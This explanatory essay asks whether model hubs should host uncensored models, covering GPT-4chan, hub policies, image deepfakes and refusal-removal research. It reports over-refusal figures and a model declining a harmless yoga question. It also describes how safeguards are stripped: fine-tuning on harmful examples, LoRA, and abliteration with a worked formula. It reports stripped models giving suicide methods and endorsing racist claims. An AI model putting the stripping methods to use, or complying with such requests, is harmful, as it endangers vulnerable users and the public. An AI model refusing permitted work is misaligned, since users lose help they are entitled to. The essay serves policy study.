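# Should model hubs host uncensored or safety-stripped AI models?

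## Model hubs, their rules and the GPT-4chan dispute of 2022

A model hub is a website where people publish, find and download AI models. The largest is Hugging Face. It held more than 2.9 million models in July 2026, according to *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026). Most of these do one specialised job, such as translating text or recognising images, according to *Hugging Face*, a public guide from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. Civitai, a smaller hub, specialises in models that make images.

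The millions of models on hubs include thousands of uncensored ones, which someone has trained or altered so that they seldom or never refuse a request. Many of these are safety-stripped models, meaning that a user removed the safeguards from an ordinary model and published the result. People debating whether hubs should host such models often conflate two questions: whether developers should let the public download their models at all, and whether hubs should distribute copies with the safeguards removed. Someone can favour open release and still want hubs to reject those copies.

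### What a hub does

A hub stores weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that a model learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own computer and change it. If the developer publishes the weights for download, the model is called open-weight. Other people can then fine-tune it, or train it further on a comparatively small set of chosen examples to change its behaviour.

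Hugging Face stores a model's weights in a repository, a folder that keeps the history of its files, according to its *Hub documentation*. The repository also holds a model card, where the uploader describes the model and its limits. The hub lists models in its search results and lets visitors try many of them in the browser, through either an inference widget (a small demo box on the model's page) or a Space (a demo page). Storage, search and demos are separate services, so a hub can withdraw one and keep the others.

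Most chatbots that companies offer to the public are trained to refuse requests they classify as harmful. This behavior is stored in the model's weights, and further training can weaken it. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can also filter inputs and outputs, monitor for abuse and close abusers' accounts, but these safeguards are not included when someone downloads a model.

No one can recall a model once it has been downloaded, because it runs without contacting the hub. If the hub deletes the page, new users can no longer get the model there, but anyone who already has a copy can keep using it and upload it elsewhere. A hub's decision in the first few days after a release therefore matters much more than its later ones.

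### GPT-4chan

Hugging Face had to make such a decision in June 2022. Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, had fine-tuned GPT-J, an open-weight language model, on posts from /pol/, the "politically incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan, where racist, antisemitic and misogynist posts are routine. Mellor (2022), in *This breaches every principle of human research ethics*, puts the training data at 134.5 million posts from three and a half years. Kilcher called the result GPT-4chan. GPT-J had no trained refusals to remove, but the fine-tuning gave it a strong tendency to produce abusive text.

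Kilcher then let the model post on /pol/, the board it was trained on, first through one bot and then through nine more. Over two 24-hour periods, the ten bots wrote about 30,000 messages, a tenth of all posts on the board in that time. Users opened threads to work out who was behind the posts, and some suspected a government agent or a team. Empty posts exposed the bots. Real users often post a picture with no text, and the model had learned to leave out the text but could not attach a picture. Mellor reports that users kept accusing each other of being bots after Kilcher had switched the bots off.

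On June 3 Kilcher published a video about the project. He put the trained model on Hugging Face, along with code for running it on a server, and set up a website where anyone could talk to it. He did not release the code for the bots. On the model card he warned that offensive output was very likely and strongly advised against using the model in the real world without strict limits. Andrey Kurenkov, then a doctoral student at Stanford, wrote a detailed chronology of the events for The Gradient, an online AI magazine.

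Hugging Face knew about the release beforehand. Lewis Tunstall, who worked there, wrote on Twitter that Kilcher had approached the company, but that its gating feature was not ready. Gating requires users to log in, accept terms or get approval before they can download a model. Tunstall thought the company should probably have asked Kilcher to wait.

At first Hugging Face kept the model up. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, explained why in KCramer's *Decision to Post*, a public discussion on the model's page. He called the bot experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" and wrote that the company would probably have tried to discourage it. After a lot of internal debate, the company had left the weights in place on the condition that Kilcher's card and video clearly warned of the model's problems and that the inference widget stayed off, so as not to make the model easier to use. Delangue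 saw scientific value in learning how a model trained on such posts would behave. He also hoped it would help researchers study places like 4chan, whose text already appears in the training data of large models.

Other users objected to the widget condition. One of them, smurtis, argued that the main danger was that someone with the weights could automatically generate and spread far more messages, as Kilcher had just demonstrated. The argument is hard to answer, because switching off the widget stopped casual visitors but not the people best able to automate abuse. Others in KCramer's thread agreed with smurtis's suggestion to take the model down until the gate was ready.

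On June 7 Hugging Face switched the gate on. Delangue had already written that the company was prioritising the feature "for ethical reasons", and he now described it as a rushed first version. Soon afterwards the company disabled access altogether. In a notice on the page, which Kurenkov reproduces in The Gradient, it said that deliberately using the model for hate speech, spam or harassment on websites that prohibit bots was misuse. This rule about use does not explain why the gate was no longer enough.

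By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times. A user called Aspie96 had copied the weights to the Internet Archive, a public digital library, and posted the link in the same thread where Delangue announced the gate. Others shared copies through Reddit, Hacker News and Kilcher's Discord server, and GPT-4chan stayed in circulation after Hugging Face closed its page.

### The TruthfulQA result

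Part of the scientific case for hosting GPT-4chan rested on its odd score on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions. GPT-4chan scored slightly better than GPT-J and OpenAI's much larger GPT-3. In his video, Kilcher announced that fine-tuning on 4chan "officially, definitively, and measurably leads to a more truthful model". Delangue also cited the score, as an insight into the limits of existing benchmarks.

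Delangue's reading holds up better than Kilcher's. Kurenkov points out in The Gradient that all three models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice version of the test, because they had learned the misconceptions that the questions target. If a model loses some of what it learned, its answers become more random and its score rises. Kurenkov expects that fine-tuning GPT-J on random strings of characters would have raised its score even more.

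GPT-4chan also improved on the version of the benchmark in which the model writes its own answers. But an answer counts as truthful if it avoids asserting something false, so an irrelevant reply can pass. The grader was itself a language model that had probably not learned to judge text like GPT-4chan's.

So the score is evidence of a weakness in TruthfulQA and almost no evidence about the model's honesty. Kilcher later argued that he had meant to show this weakness. Mellor reports that Kilcher admitted the benchmark's shortcomings, but Kurenkov knew of no place where Kilcher had presented the result that way. Either way, researchers could have checked the finding with a gated copy of the model.

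### Running the bots and sharing the model

Critics raised two objections, one to Kilcher's bots and the other involving a model hub. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a medical doctor and AI safety researcher at the University of Adelaide, raised both. She wrote that Kilcher had used the bots to experiment on people without their knowledge or consent, on a forum with many teenage users and a known risk of radicalisation, and that no research ethics board would have approved the experiment.

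The best-known protest was also about the bots. On June 21 the Stanford professors Percy Liang and Rob Reich circulated a statement titled "Condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan". By July 5 it had 360 signatures, including that of the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. Liang and Reich called the deployment a clear example of irresponsible practice, because Kilcher had posted tens of thousands of hateful messages without disclosing that a machine wrote them. They allowed that one could imagine a reasonable case for training a model on toxic speech, for instance to detect it. They asked nothing of Hugging Face, so the signatures are not evidence that 360 researchers wanted the hub to remove the model.

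Kilcher described the project as a prank. He told *The Verge* that bots and foul language are "completely expected on /pol/" and that people there had been puzzled at worst. Some commentators took his side. Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* included the complaint that a condemnation letter against one independent researcher looked like "unnecessary pitchfork behaviour". Kurenkov granted that 4chan was already full of bots and abuse, but thought the posts had still reinforced the board's culture, if only slightly. Kilcher ran the bots himself, and Hugging Face's role was to store and display the model.

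Only the objection to sharing the model concerns hubs. In KCramer's thread, Oakden-Rayner agreed that there was nothing wrong with building a model from 4chan posts and testing it. She was concerned that anybody could download it, after its author had shown what it could do. She proposed the arrangement that medical researchers use for sensitive data, in which applicants register, describe their project and sign an agreement. For one well-known collection of hospital records, they must first pass a course in research ethics.

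Kilcher responded by asking her for a concrete instance of harm that came from having this model available and that nobody could have caused with GPT-2, GPT-J or a simple database of swear words. This is an argument about marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do without it, and it has been central to the dispute over uncensored models ever since. The argument had some force in this case because GPT-J and the set of 4chan posts, which other researchers had published earlier, were both free to download, and a competent programmer could have used them to make something similar.

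Kurenkov replied that most people are not in that position. Kilcher had explained the method, supplied a finished model and published the code to run it, which together cover the first several steps towards a hate-speech bot. Kilcher conceded that the effect of more information is "never exactly zero" but doubted that it was significant here, and nobody measured it. His critics argued that harm was likely but gave no example of it. Demanding proof within days of the release was a weak test, however, because an abusive post does not show which model wrote it. Kurenkov was sure that academics did not account for the 1,400 downloads, but he offered no data on who had downloaded the model.

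Kilcher kept the logs of the bots' conversations private and invited researchers to write to him for them. Kurenkov thought he could have done the same with the model. Hubs can do this at scale by gating access to a model, but the gate has to be in place on the day of release, because a single ungated day is enough for someone to make a public copy.

### The rules that followed

Delangue had admitted in the thread that Hugging Face was "still just scratching the surface" of ethics reviews. The company later set out a general approach in its newsletter. *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* rejected an "all-or-nothing" view of open releases, arguing that the good or harm a model does depends on its context. It called for more options between publishing a model and withholding it. Hugging Face said it would consider where a model came from, how its developers handle it and how people have used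 it.

Hubs have generally used similar tools: licences, limits on access and use, automated moderation, and openly developed policies. Each has an obvious gap. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but it stops only people who care about breaking it. Gated access mainly deters casual visitors, though it also gives the hub or the uploader some idea of who is asking. Automated checks work better on text and pictures than on model weights, because a file of numbers does not show what a model will write until someone runs it.

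Hugging Face relies on users for much of its moderation. Anyone can report a repository as an ethical or legal problem, which opens a public discussion, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*. Uploaders can add a "not-for-all-audiences" tag, which makes visitors click through a warning before they see the model card, according to ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms. Staff also ask for the tag, as one did in no-mad's *Add the "Not-For-All-Audiences" Tag*. Tagging a model does not remove its weights from the hub. Hugging Face can also rank a model lower in its listings, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face may unrank Content* (2026), and it can go further by disabling access or suspending the account.

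In June 2023 Hugging Face rewrote its content policy around consent. *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) presented consent as a core value and applied it both to what users see on the site and to how models represent people's identities. This works well for sexual images of a real person, because an identifiable individual either agreed or did not. It gives less guidance on text models, because it is unclear whose consent is missing when a model explains how to pick a lock or writes an insult about nobody in particular.

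The current policy is dated April 10, 2025. ConductAtlas last captured it in October 2026 and has recorded no change since it began tracking the document that May. The policy's clauses use several different tests.

Hugging Face restricts sexual content "used for harassment, bullying, or created without explicit consent", and any sexual content involving minors, according to the policy wording preserved in ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*. It also restricts content "promoting discrimination or hate speech". GPT-4chan might well fall under that rule today, since its training pushed it towards such speech whatever the prompt. The rule is much less likely to cover a general model that will write a slur when a user asks for one.

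Whether content breaks the computer security rules depends on its purpose. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* reproduces a ban on content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", followed by one on content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code". The second ban reads most naturally as a rule about attacks on the site and its users, because it appears among rules against cryptomining, spam and fake likes, as ConductAtlas' *Platform Abuse and Security Violations* shows. The word "generate" could, however, also cover a model that writes malware on request. GitHub, the main site for sharing code, also considers purpose, but its rules are broader. Its *Synthetic media and AI tools* policy bars projects designed for making child abuse material, terrorist propaganda or sexual images of people without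 their consent, as well as projects that only encourage or suggest making such content. GitHub judges each project in context, including how its makers configure and market it.

None of these Hugging Face clauses mentions refusals or safety training. A model that never refuses a request does not break them for that reason alone, as long as its maker did not build it for a prohibited purpose.

However, one clause requires users to take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that someone could use their upload to produce child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. Good intentions do not satisfy this requirement, because it concerns risk. Someone who strips the refusals from a capable model and takes no precautions before uploading it has arguably raised that risk. It is unclear whether the clause applies outside Australia. ConductAtlas indexes it as a duty on Australian users, and Digital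 Watch's *Australia moves to curb nudify tools after eSafety action* reports that Hugging Face changed its terms after warnings from Australia's regulator. The policy also does not specify what steps would be appropriate for a text model.

Hugging Face also reserves the right to moderate content that its rules don't list. Its policy says, "We may also moderate other types of Content in response to evolving challenges", again with consent as the guiding value. ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation* notes that this clause sets no criteria, procedure or notice period. Hugging Face can therefore take down an uncensored model that breaks none of the listed rules, or leave thousands of such models up.

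## Uncensored language models from 2023: how they are made and why people want them

Unlike GPT-4chan, most of the chat models that hobbyists were downloading a year later refused some requests, and some hobbyists began publishing versions with the refusals removed. One was Eric Hartford, a former Microsoft software engineer, who explained his method and reasons in a May 2023 essay, *Uncensored Models*. The essay accompanied a set of models called WizardLM-Uncensored, and later that year he started a second series, Dolphin.

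### Hartford's method

Developers usually make a chat model by training a base model to predict text, then fine-tuning it on questions paired with answers so that it learns to hold a conversation. In 2023, makers of open chat models often got the answers from ChatGPT. Some of those answers were refusals, and a model trained on them learned when to refuse and how to word the refusal.

In an example Hartford gives from the WizardLM training data, a user sets a word puzzle in which a spy must hide "MEET ME TONIGHT" in a list of quotations about success. The answer is a refusal to help with "illegal or unethical activities, including espionage".

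Hartford deleted the refusals, along with answers he considered biased, and trained the base model on the rest exactly as WizardLM's developers had. The training took about a day on rented hardware. For Dolphin, he and his collaborators filtered a much larger set of about 4.5 million answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, according to his announcement, *Dolphin*.

Strictly speaking, these models are uncensored but not safety-stripped, because Hartford trained a base model without teaching it to refuse rather than removing refusals from a finished model. A hub that banned only the removal of safeguards would therefore still allow WizardLM-Uncensored. Requiring safeguards would exclude it, but would also exclude ordinary base models.

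Models made this way can also still refuse requests, despite being called "uncensored". In *Model is not uncensored*, a discussion on Hugging Face, a user complained that a Dolphin model would not explain how to make methamphetamine, and suspected that the filter had missed some refusals. Hartford replied that "uncensored" meant only that the training data contained no refusals, and that he could not undo what the base model had already learned. Going further would have required training it on examples of unethical answers, which he called "a step I am unwilling to take".

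### His arguments and the replies to them

Hartford uses "alignment" to mean training a model to follow certain values. He calls it a good thing for popular public chatbots, but argues that people should also be able to get models without it.

He first argues that ChatGPT's answers tend to fit American popular culture and lean liberal, and that models trained on them inherit this. He says Christians, Muslims, Democrats and Republicans each "deserve their model". A reader replied under the essay that someone who deletes "biased" answers must decide which ones are biased, and so gives the model a different bias. Deleting refusals also does not produce a Muslim model or a Republican one, and these groups mostly agree about whether a chatbot should help build a bomb. The argument supports training a variety of models better than it supports models that refuse nothing.

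Hartford is more convincing when he writes that alignment blocks legitimate uses. Novelists write about murder and torture, adults enjoy erotic role-play, and someone can be curious about bombs without wanting to build one. Alignment can also interfere with legal work. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) examined a model for translating and summarising court material, and found sanitised wording in 12.3% of its summaries. After abliteration, which removes refusals by editing the model's weights, the figure fell to 3.7%, and the model no longer refused any safe requests.

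The best counterargument comes from the same study, in which the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose from 14.5% to 55.5%. A publicly available abliterated version of the same model answered 82.5%. A court could accept a model that answers more harmful requests because it controls who uses its system, but a hub that publishes the model for everyone cannot limit it to people with good reasons to use it.

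Hartford's best-known argument is about ownership: "It's my computer, it should do what I want." He says his toaster, car and knife do what he wants, and he thinks his AI should too. In *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*, Hartford published a reply he had asked GPT-4 to write, which objected that a toaster, unlike an AI model, does not have far-reaching effects on society. He then had GPT-4 write a counter-rebuttal, which answered that societies let people drive and punish those who drive dangerously. Hartford called his own argument "stronger and, of course, correct".

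Ownership gives people a good claim to alter and run a model at home, but it does not oblige a website to distribute the result. Most people cannot retrain a model, however, so in practice the freedom to use an altered model is hard to separate from its distribution. In the *Model is not uncensored* thread, one user thanked Hartford on behalf of those without the hardware. Hosting gives the control that Hartford wants for these people to those who would misuse it as well.

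His last argument, a technical one, is that anyone who wants to give a model their own values should start from one without built-in values and add alignment as a separate layer. He told 404 Media, in *Andreessen Horowitz Funds ‘Uncensored’ AI*, that the choice of values belongs to whoever runs the service, so that a Catholic charity and Planned Parenthood can each have an AI that suits them. On the model card for *dolphin 2.2 70b*, Hartford advises adding such a layer before offering the model to the public, because the model will comply with any request, "even unethical ones". A business may well do this because it has customers and legal risks to consider, but someone running the model alone at home has little reason to.

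For those people, Hartford relies on personal responsibility. He ends his essay by telling readers they are responsible for what they do with the output, as they would be with a knife, a car or a lighter. The card for *WizardLM-30B-Uncensored*, from Quixi AI, the group he founded, adds that publishing the model's output is the same as publishing one's own words.

This principle covers a user who harms somebody else and can be identified, but it works poorly when the user is the one at risk. When 404 Media's reporter asked a small Dolphin model about suicide, the model first gave a warning and a hotline number, but described methods when the reporter insisted. ChatGPT declined to answer. Uncensored models don't all behave the same way, though. When asked about race and intelligence, WizardLM-7B-Uncensored partly endorsed a racist claim that the Dolphin model rejected as unscientific.

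### What people use them for

Hartford's group promotes Dolphin mainly as a way to gain privacy and control. On the card for *Dolphin 3.0 Llama 3.1 8B*, Hartford, Gitter and BlouseJury complain that companies such as OpenAI can read customers' queries, change or retire a model without warning, and impose one set of values on every application. The first two complaints are reasons to use any open-weight model, even one that refuses requests, so only the third is a reason to want an uncensored one. The group's Hugging Face page lists "The Right to Keep and Bear Computations" among its values, a phrase modeled on the Second Amendment to the US Constitution.

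Role-play is another common use. In June 2026, the Dolphin account's most recently updated models were all versions of Venice-Role-Play-Uncensored. A commenter on Hartford's essay suspected that erotic role-play was the real motive behind the talk of principle.

Some hobbyists want to remove political censorship. In the Hugging Face forum post *Please tell me that HF doesn't actually humour reports from PRC nationalists*, Nafnlaus (2025) complained about a report against ShrimpMoss, a dataset for removing Chinese government censorship from models. ShrimpMoss is the strongest example for Hartford's argument about culture, because the refusals it targets reflect one government's politics. A hub that banned all tools for removing refusals would also ban ShrimpMoss.

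Professionals want uncensored models for their own reasons. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) treats refusals as an obstacle to lawful military work. Researchers who study the security of AI-written code want to know what a model can do once it stops refusing. *Willing but Unable* (2026) tested code models of three sizes for this purpose. The largest refused every request in the test before abliteration, but afterwards it wrote syntactically valid code at least 95% of the time.

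It is harder to say how common each use is. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) analysed 8,608 Hugging Face repositories whose names, tags or cards suggested weakened safeguards. More than half were in a format designed for ordinary home computers, and the 20 largest providers accounted for nearly 86% of downloads. Twenty of the models were tested and complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. But the search terms included "roleplay", so the collection probably includes models from which nobody had removed safeguards. Hugging Face also counts downloads rather than people, and a download does not show what someone wanted the model for, so there is little evidence for claims that most users are novelists or that many are criminals.

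### Removing refusals by fine-tuning

In October 2023, two groups of researchers showed how little it takes to remove refusals from a finished chat model.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's service, and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat. They trained each model on ten harmful questions with harmful answers, which cost less than $0.20 for GPT-3.5. They then gave both models 330 new harmful requests, had GPT-4 grade the replies from 1 to 5, and counted how many got the worst grade.

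They repeated the test with two other kinds of training data. One was ten innocuous conversations in which the model took on the identity of an "absolutely obedient agent", and the other was Alpaca, a popular set of ordinary instructions.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, most harmful replies | Llama-2-7b-Chat, most harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| Ten harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
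| Ten "obedient agent" examples (highest result) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |

The Alpaca result makes a hub's rules harder to write, because people who fine-tune a model for an ordinary purpose can weaken its refusals without meaning to or noticing. A rule against any model with weaker refusals than the original would probably prohibit many of their uploads, so a workable rule would have to consider how much the refusals had weakened or what the uploader intended.

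In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) fine-tuned the largest Llama 2 model with LoRA, a cheap method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. With one GPU and less than $200, they cut refusals on their test of 783 harmful requests from 744 to 5. The model's score on a broad knowledge test went from 0.62 to 0.63, so it had not become less capable by that measure.

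Lermen and colleagues published their results but withheld the altered model, the training data and the exact method to make misuse harder. This shows that researchers can demonstrate the weakness without distributing a stripped model. They also urged developers to test for such tampering before releasing weights, but few seem to have done so. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, with published results from such a test before release.

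The defences that researchers had tested by 2026 do not reliably hold. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) got past two of them without fine-tuning, raising the success rate of harmful requests from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

### Abliteration

Unlike fine-tuning, abliteration doesn't require examples of the answers the model should give, only the questions. It comes from research into what happens inside a model when it refuses.

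As a language model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation, which the next layer uses. For *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues recorded these activations for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They averaged the activations in each group and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one, which gave a direction along which the two kinds of prompt differ. They calculated a direction for every layer and for several positions at the end of the prompt, then kept the direction that controlled refusal best with the least effect on anything else.

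Removing this direction from the activations largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, while adding it made them refuse harmless ones. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because the poses could be dangerous.

To remove a direction, one subtracts the part of the activation that lies along it. If x is the activation and r is the direction, scaled to length 1, the new activation is

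x′ = x − (r · x) r

where r · x means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (4, 5) for harmful prompts and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives r = (0.6, 0.8). For a harmful prompt with the activation x = (5, 5), r · x = 3 + 4 = 7, and 7 times r is (4.2, 5.6). Subtracting this from x leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along r because 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. This removes one of the two dimensions in the example, but a real activation has thousands, which helps explain why most of the model's other abilities survive.

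Abliteration makes the change permanent by editing the weights so that no layer can produce anything along r. Arditi and colleagues showed that this is mathematically equivalent to correcting the activations each time the model runs. They estimated the cost for a model with 70 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights) at less than $5.

The experiments covered 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. On a standard set of 159 harmful requests, the edited Qwen 7B complied with 79.2%. The edited Llama 2 7B complied with 22.6% when it had Meta's default instructions, which tell it to be safe, and 79.9% without them. The higher figure is more relevant to a downloaded model, since anyone who runs it can delete the instructions.

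For the largest model in each family, scores on tests of knowledge, science and mathematics changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. But scores on TruthfulQA, the benchmark on which GPT-4chan did oddly well, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points, perhaps because its questions about conspiracies and stereotypes are close to the subjects that models learn to refuse.

Arditi and colleagues argued that their method does not substantially change the risk of releasing weights, since people could already remove refusals by fine-tuning. Kilcher made the same marginal-risk argument. It is stronger for a published method than for a finished model, because someone who downloads a finished model needs neither the $5 nor the expertise to remove refusals.

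Later research has complicated the idea of a single refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 sets of refusals and found that each had its own direction. Refusals on safety grounds resembled one another more than they resembled other kinds, such as statements that the model lacks an ability. Other work, summarised in *Minionese* (2026), found that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, so a model that has stopped refusing may still internally classify a request as harmful.

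The edit also affects behaviour unrelated to refusal. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, had two models and their abliterated copies predict whether Polish shares would rise or fall in the coming week, 21,600 times in all. The originals never refused this task, yet the abliterated copies predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points for Google's Gemma and 7.4 for Alibaba's Qwen. Both copies also used fewer words of doubt when asked to criticise their own decisions. Stated confidence fell slightly for Gemma and rose for Qwen, though none of the models could predict the market.

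Fafuła used one task, in one language, with models that a single hobbyist had abliterated, so the size of these effects may not hold elsewhere. The study still undermines the common description of an abliterated model as the original minus its refusals. The abliterated Gemma also came with an outdated formatting file that garbled users' instructions, so Fafuła had to discard that run and collect the data again. People who download a stranger's altered copy may get changes that the uploader did not intend or know about.

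The effect on general ability varies. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) measured 42 altered models and found average changes ranging from a loss of 4.2 percentage points to a gain of 0.9. It also compared four recent model families with their predecessors and found that the newer ones were not uniformly harder to strip.

### Llama's terms and the models built on it

Hartford built many of his models on Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, so Meta's terms apply to them. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, the licence allows developers to create and redistribute their own models based on Llama, but they must follow a use policy. Under the *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy*, users agree not to use the model, "or allow others to use" it, for many purposes, including violence, child exploitation, malicious code, illegal drugs and the promotion of suicide.

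The Llama 3 policy does not mention refusals or safety training, so removing them does not in itself break it. Publishing the result might, depending on what "allow others to use" means. Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* has the same wording, and it covers dolphin 2.2 70b, which Hartford advertised as complying with unethical requests. On a broad reading, he allowed every use that he did nothing to prevent. In his defence, he warned users about the model, and Meta asks developers in the Llama 3 policy to disclose known dangers. Meta also publishes base versions of Llama without its chat training, and Dolphin 3.0 started from one of these. Each generation of Llama has its own policy, so this reading of the Llama 3 text may not hold for later ones.

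It is unclear whether Meta has ever enforced a use policy against an uncensored derivative. Dolphin 3.0 was still on Hugging Face in August 2026, with "Llama" in its name and 92,782 downloads in a month. Meta has an email address for reporting violations, but it cannot see what people do with a model they have downloaded, so it depends largely on others to tell it.

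## Image models, 2023 to 2026: child abuse material, deepfakes and new laws

An image model's output can itself be illegal, whereas a text model's output, such as instructions for making a weapon, usually causes harm only if someone acts on it. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* notes that child sexual abuse material (CSAM) made with AI is illegal under UK law. A growing number of countries also outlaw non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual images of real people made or shared without their consent.

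The word "uncensored" also fits image models less well, because many were never trained to refuse requests. Stable Diffusion, the open-weight family that made image generation popular with hobbyists, came with a separate program that checks each generated image and blocks explicit ones. Anyone who runs the model on their own computer can switch off that program without changing the weights.

Image hobbyists also share small add-on files that teach a model one subject. They make these files with LoRA, the same cheap method that Lermen and colleagues used to remove Llama 2's refusals. Making a file that depicts a particular person takes a consumer-grade computer, 15 minutes and as few as 20 pictures, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators*. An image model that loads the file can produce any number of new pictures of that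 person, although the file itself contains no photographs.

A hub can often judge the purpose of such a file more easily than that of an uncensored language model, because many of these add-ons depict one named woman and carry the tag "porn" or "nude".

### LAION-5B and Stable Diffusion 1.5

The first big child-safety dispute about open image models concerned their training data. In 2022 LAION, a German non-profit, published LAION-5B, a list of nearly six billion links to pictures on the web, each with a caption. The makers of Stable Diffusion trained early versions on part of it. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research centre that studied online abuse, reported that some of the links led to child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

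Thiel searched for the pictures without looking at them. He started with entries that LAION's software had scored as very likely to be unsafe, and sent the links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares a picture's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. He then looked for other entries that closely resembled the matches. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection helped check the results. Thiel counted 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. He considered the total a significant undercount, because many links no longer worked and the fingerprint databases were incomplete.

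Even so, the suspected entries made up fewer than one in a million of the dataset's entries. Thiel thought the abuse images probably had some influence on Stable Diffusion's ability to produce such images, but he did not argue that they explained it. A model that has learned what children look like and what sexual acts look like can combine the two. Cleaning the data therefore removes a wrong to the children in the pictures, but it does not make a model safe if the model has also learned from adult pornography.

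LAION took the dataset offline at once. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links with the help of child-protection organisations. The cleanup did not change models that developers had already trained on the old list. Thiel had recommended that people stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked added safeguards, wherever feasible.

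Stable Diffusion 1.5 stayed on Hugging Face for another eight months. Runway, the company that had uploaded it, deleted it in the same week that Re-LAION-5B appeared. Runway described this as a planned retirement of research models it no longer maintained, and did not attribute it to child safety. The best-known removal in this period was therefore the uploader's decision. Other users put a copy back on Hugging Face under a new account name.

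Abuse images are easier to count than to trace to a model. In 2025 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse material and has it taken down, identified 8,029 realistic AI-made abuse images and videos, 14% more than the year before, according to its *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* (2026). AI-generated pictures were about 1% of the abuse images the charity acted on that year. Its analysts often see new images of known victims, because offenders use pictures of real children to train models. This suggests that offenders use custom add-ons and not only general models, but it does not show how many got their tools from a hub.

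### Safety by Design

In April 2024 the child-protection group Thorn and the non-profit All Tech Is Human published a set of commitments called Safety by Design. The first signatories included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Stability AI and Civitai, but not Hugging Face.

Two of the commitments directly concern hubs. Companies that host other people's models promise to have clear rules against models that generate CSAM and to host as few of them as possible. They also promise to remove models and "nudifying" services built for abusing children. The first promise is broader because a model can generate CSAM even if its maker did not intend it. The principles are voluntary and do not include a test that a model must pass before a hub accepts it.

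Civitai also fell short on testing. Thorn's first progress report on the site, later in 2024, still listed two large tasks as unfinished: assessing new models before hosting them and reviewing those it already hosted. By then Civitai had put filters on its own image generator, where it could read each prompt. Checking a library of other people's files is much harder, and running an image model to test it may itself produce illegal images.

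The principles protect children. They did not require Civitai to remove models of adults, and the site went on hosting those for another year.

### Civitai's ban on models of real people

*Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), a study led by Will Hawkins of the Oxford Internet Institute, counted almost 35,000 downloadable add-ons and other model variants for depicting identifiable people. Most were on Civitai. People had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since late 2022, and 96% of the variants depicted women, from film stars to Instagram users with modest followings. Many uploaders advertised their variants for making sexual images, though download counts don't show how many such images people made.

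Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* attributes the ban to pressure from payment processors, which did not want to be associated with such material. The site then deleted at least 50,000 models, according to a count by Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, researchers at the University of Zurich. Payment companies thus brought about a removal that voluntary child-safety commitments, in place for a year, had not been designed to achieve. But these companies have no particular expertise in AI, and they could also force out lawful erotica by threatening to withdraw card payments.

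Civitai gave uploaders short notice, and users had already begun organising on Discord to save the models. They copied the models to Hugging Face, some using software that moved files in batches. 404 Media found more than 5,000 of the deleted models there in July 2025.

The archivists gave the copies names such as "Test model", so a search for a celebrity on Hugging Face would not find them. They built a separate website to index them. A visitor could enter a model's old name, old address or hash (a string of characters calculated from the file's contents) and get sample pictures and a link to the copy on Hugging Face.

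When one hub acts alone, much of what it deletes can move to another hub. The ban still had some effect, since the 5,000 copies that 404 Media found are about a tenth of what Civitai deleted, and people now needed to know about the index to find them. But Hugging Face gave the archive free storage and reliable downloads, which a small group of hobbyists would otherwise have had to arrange themselves.

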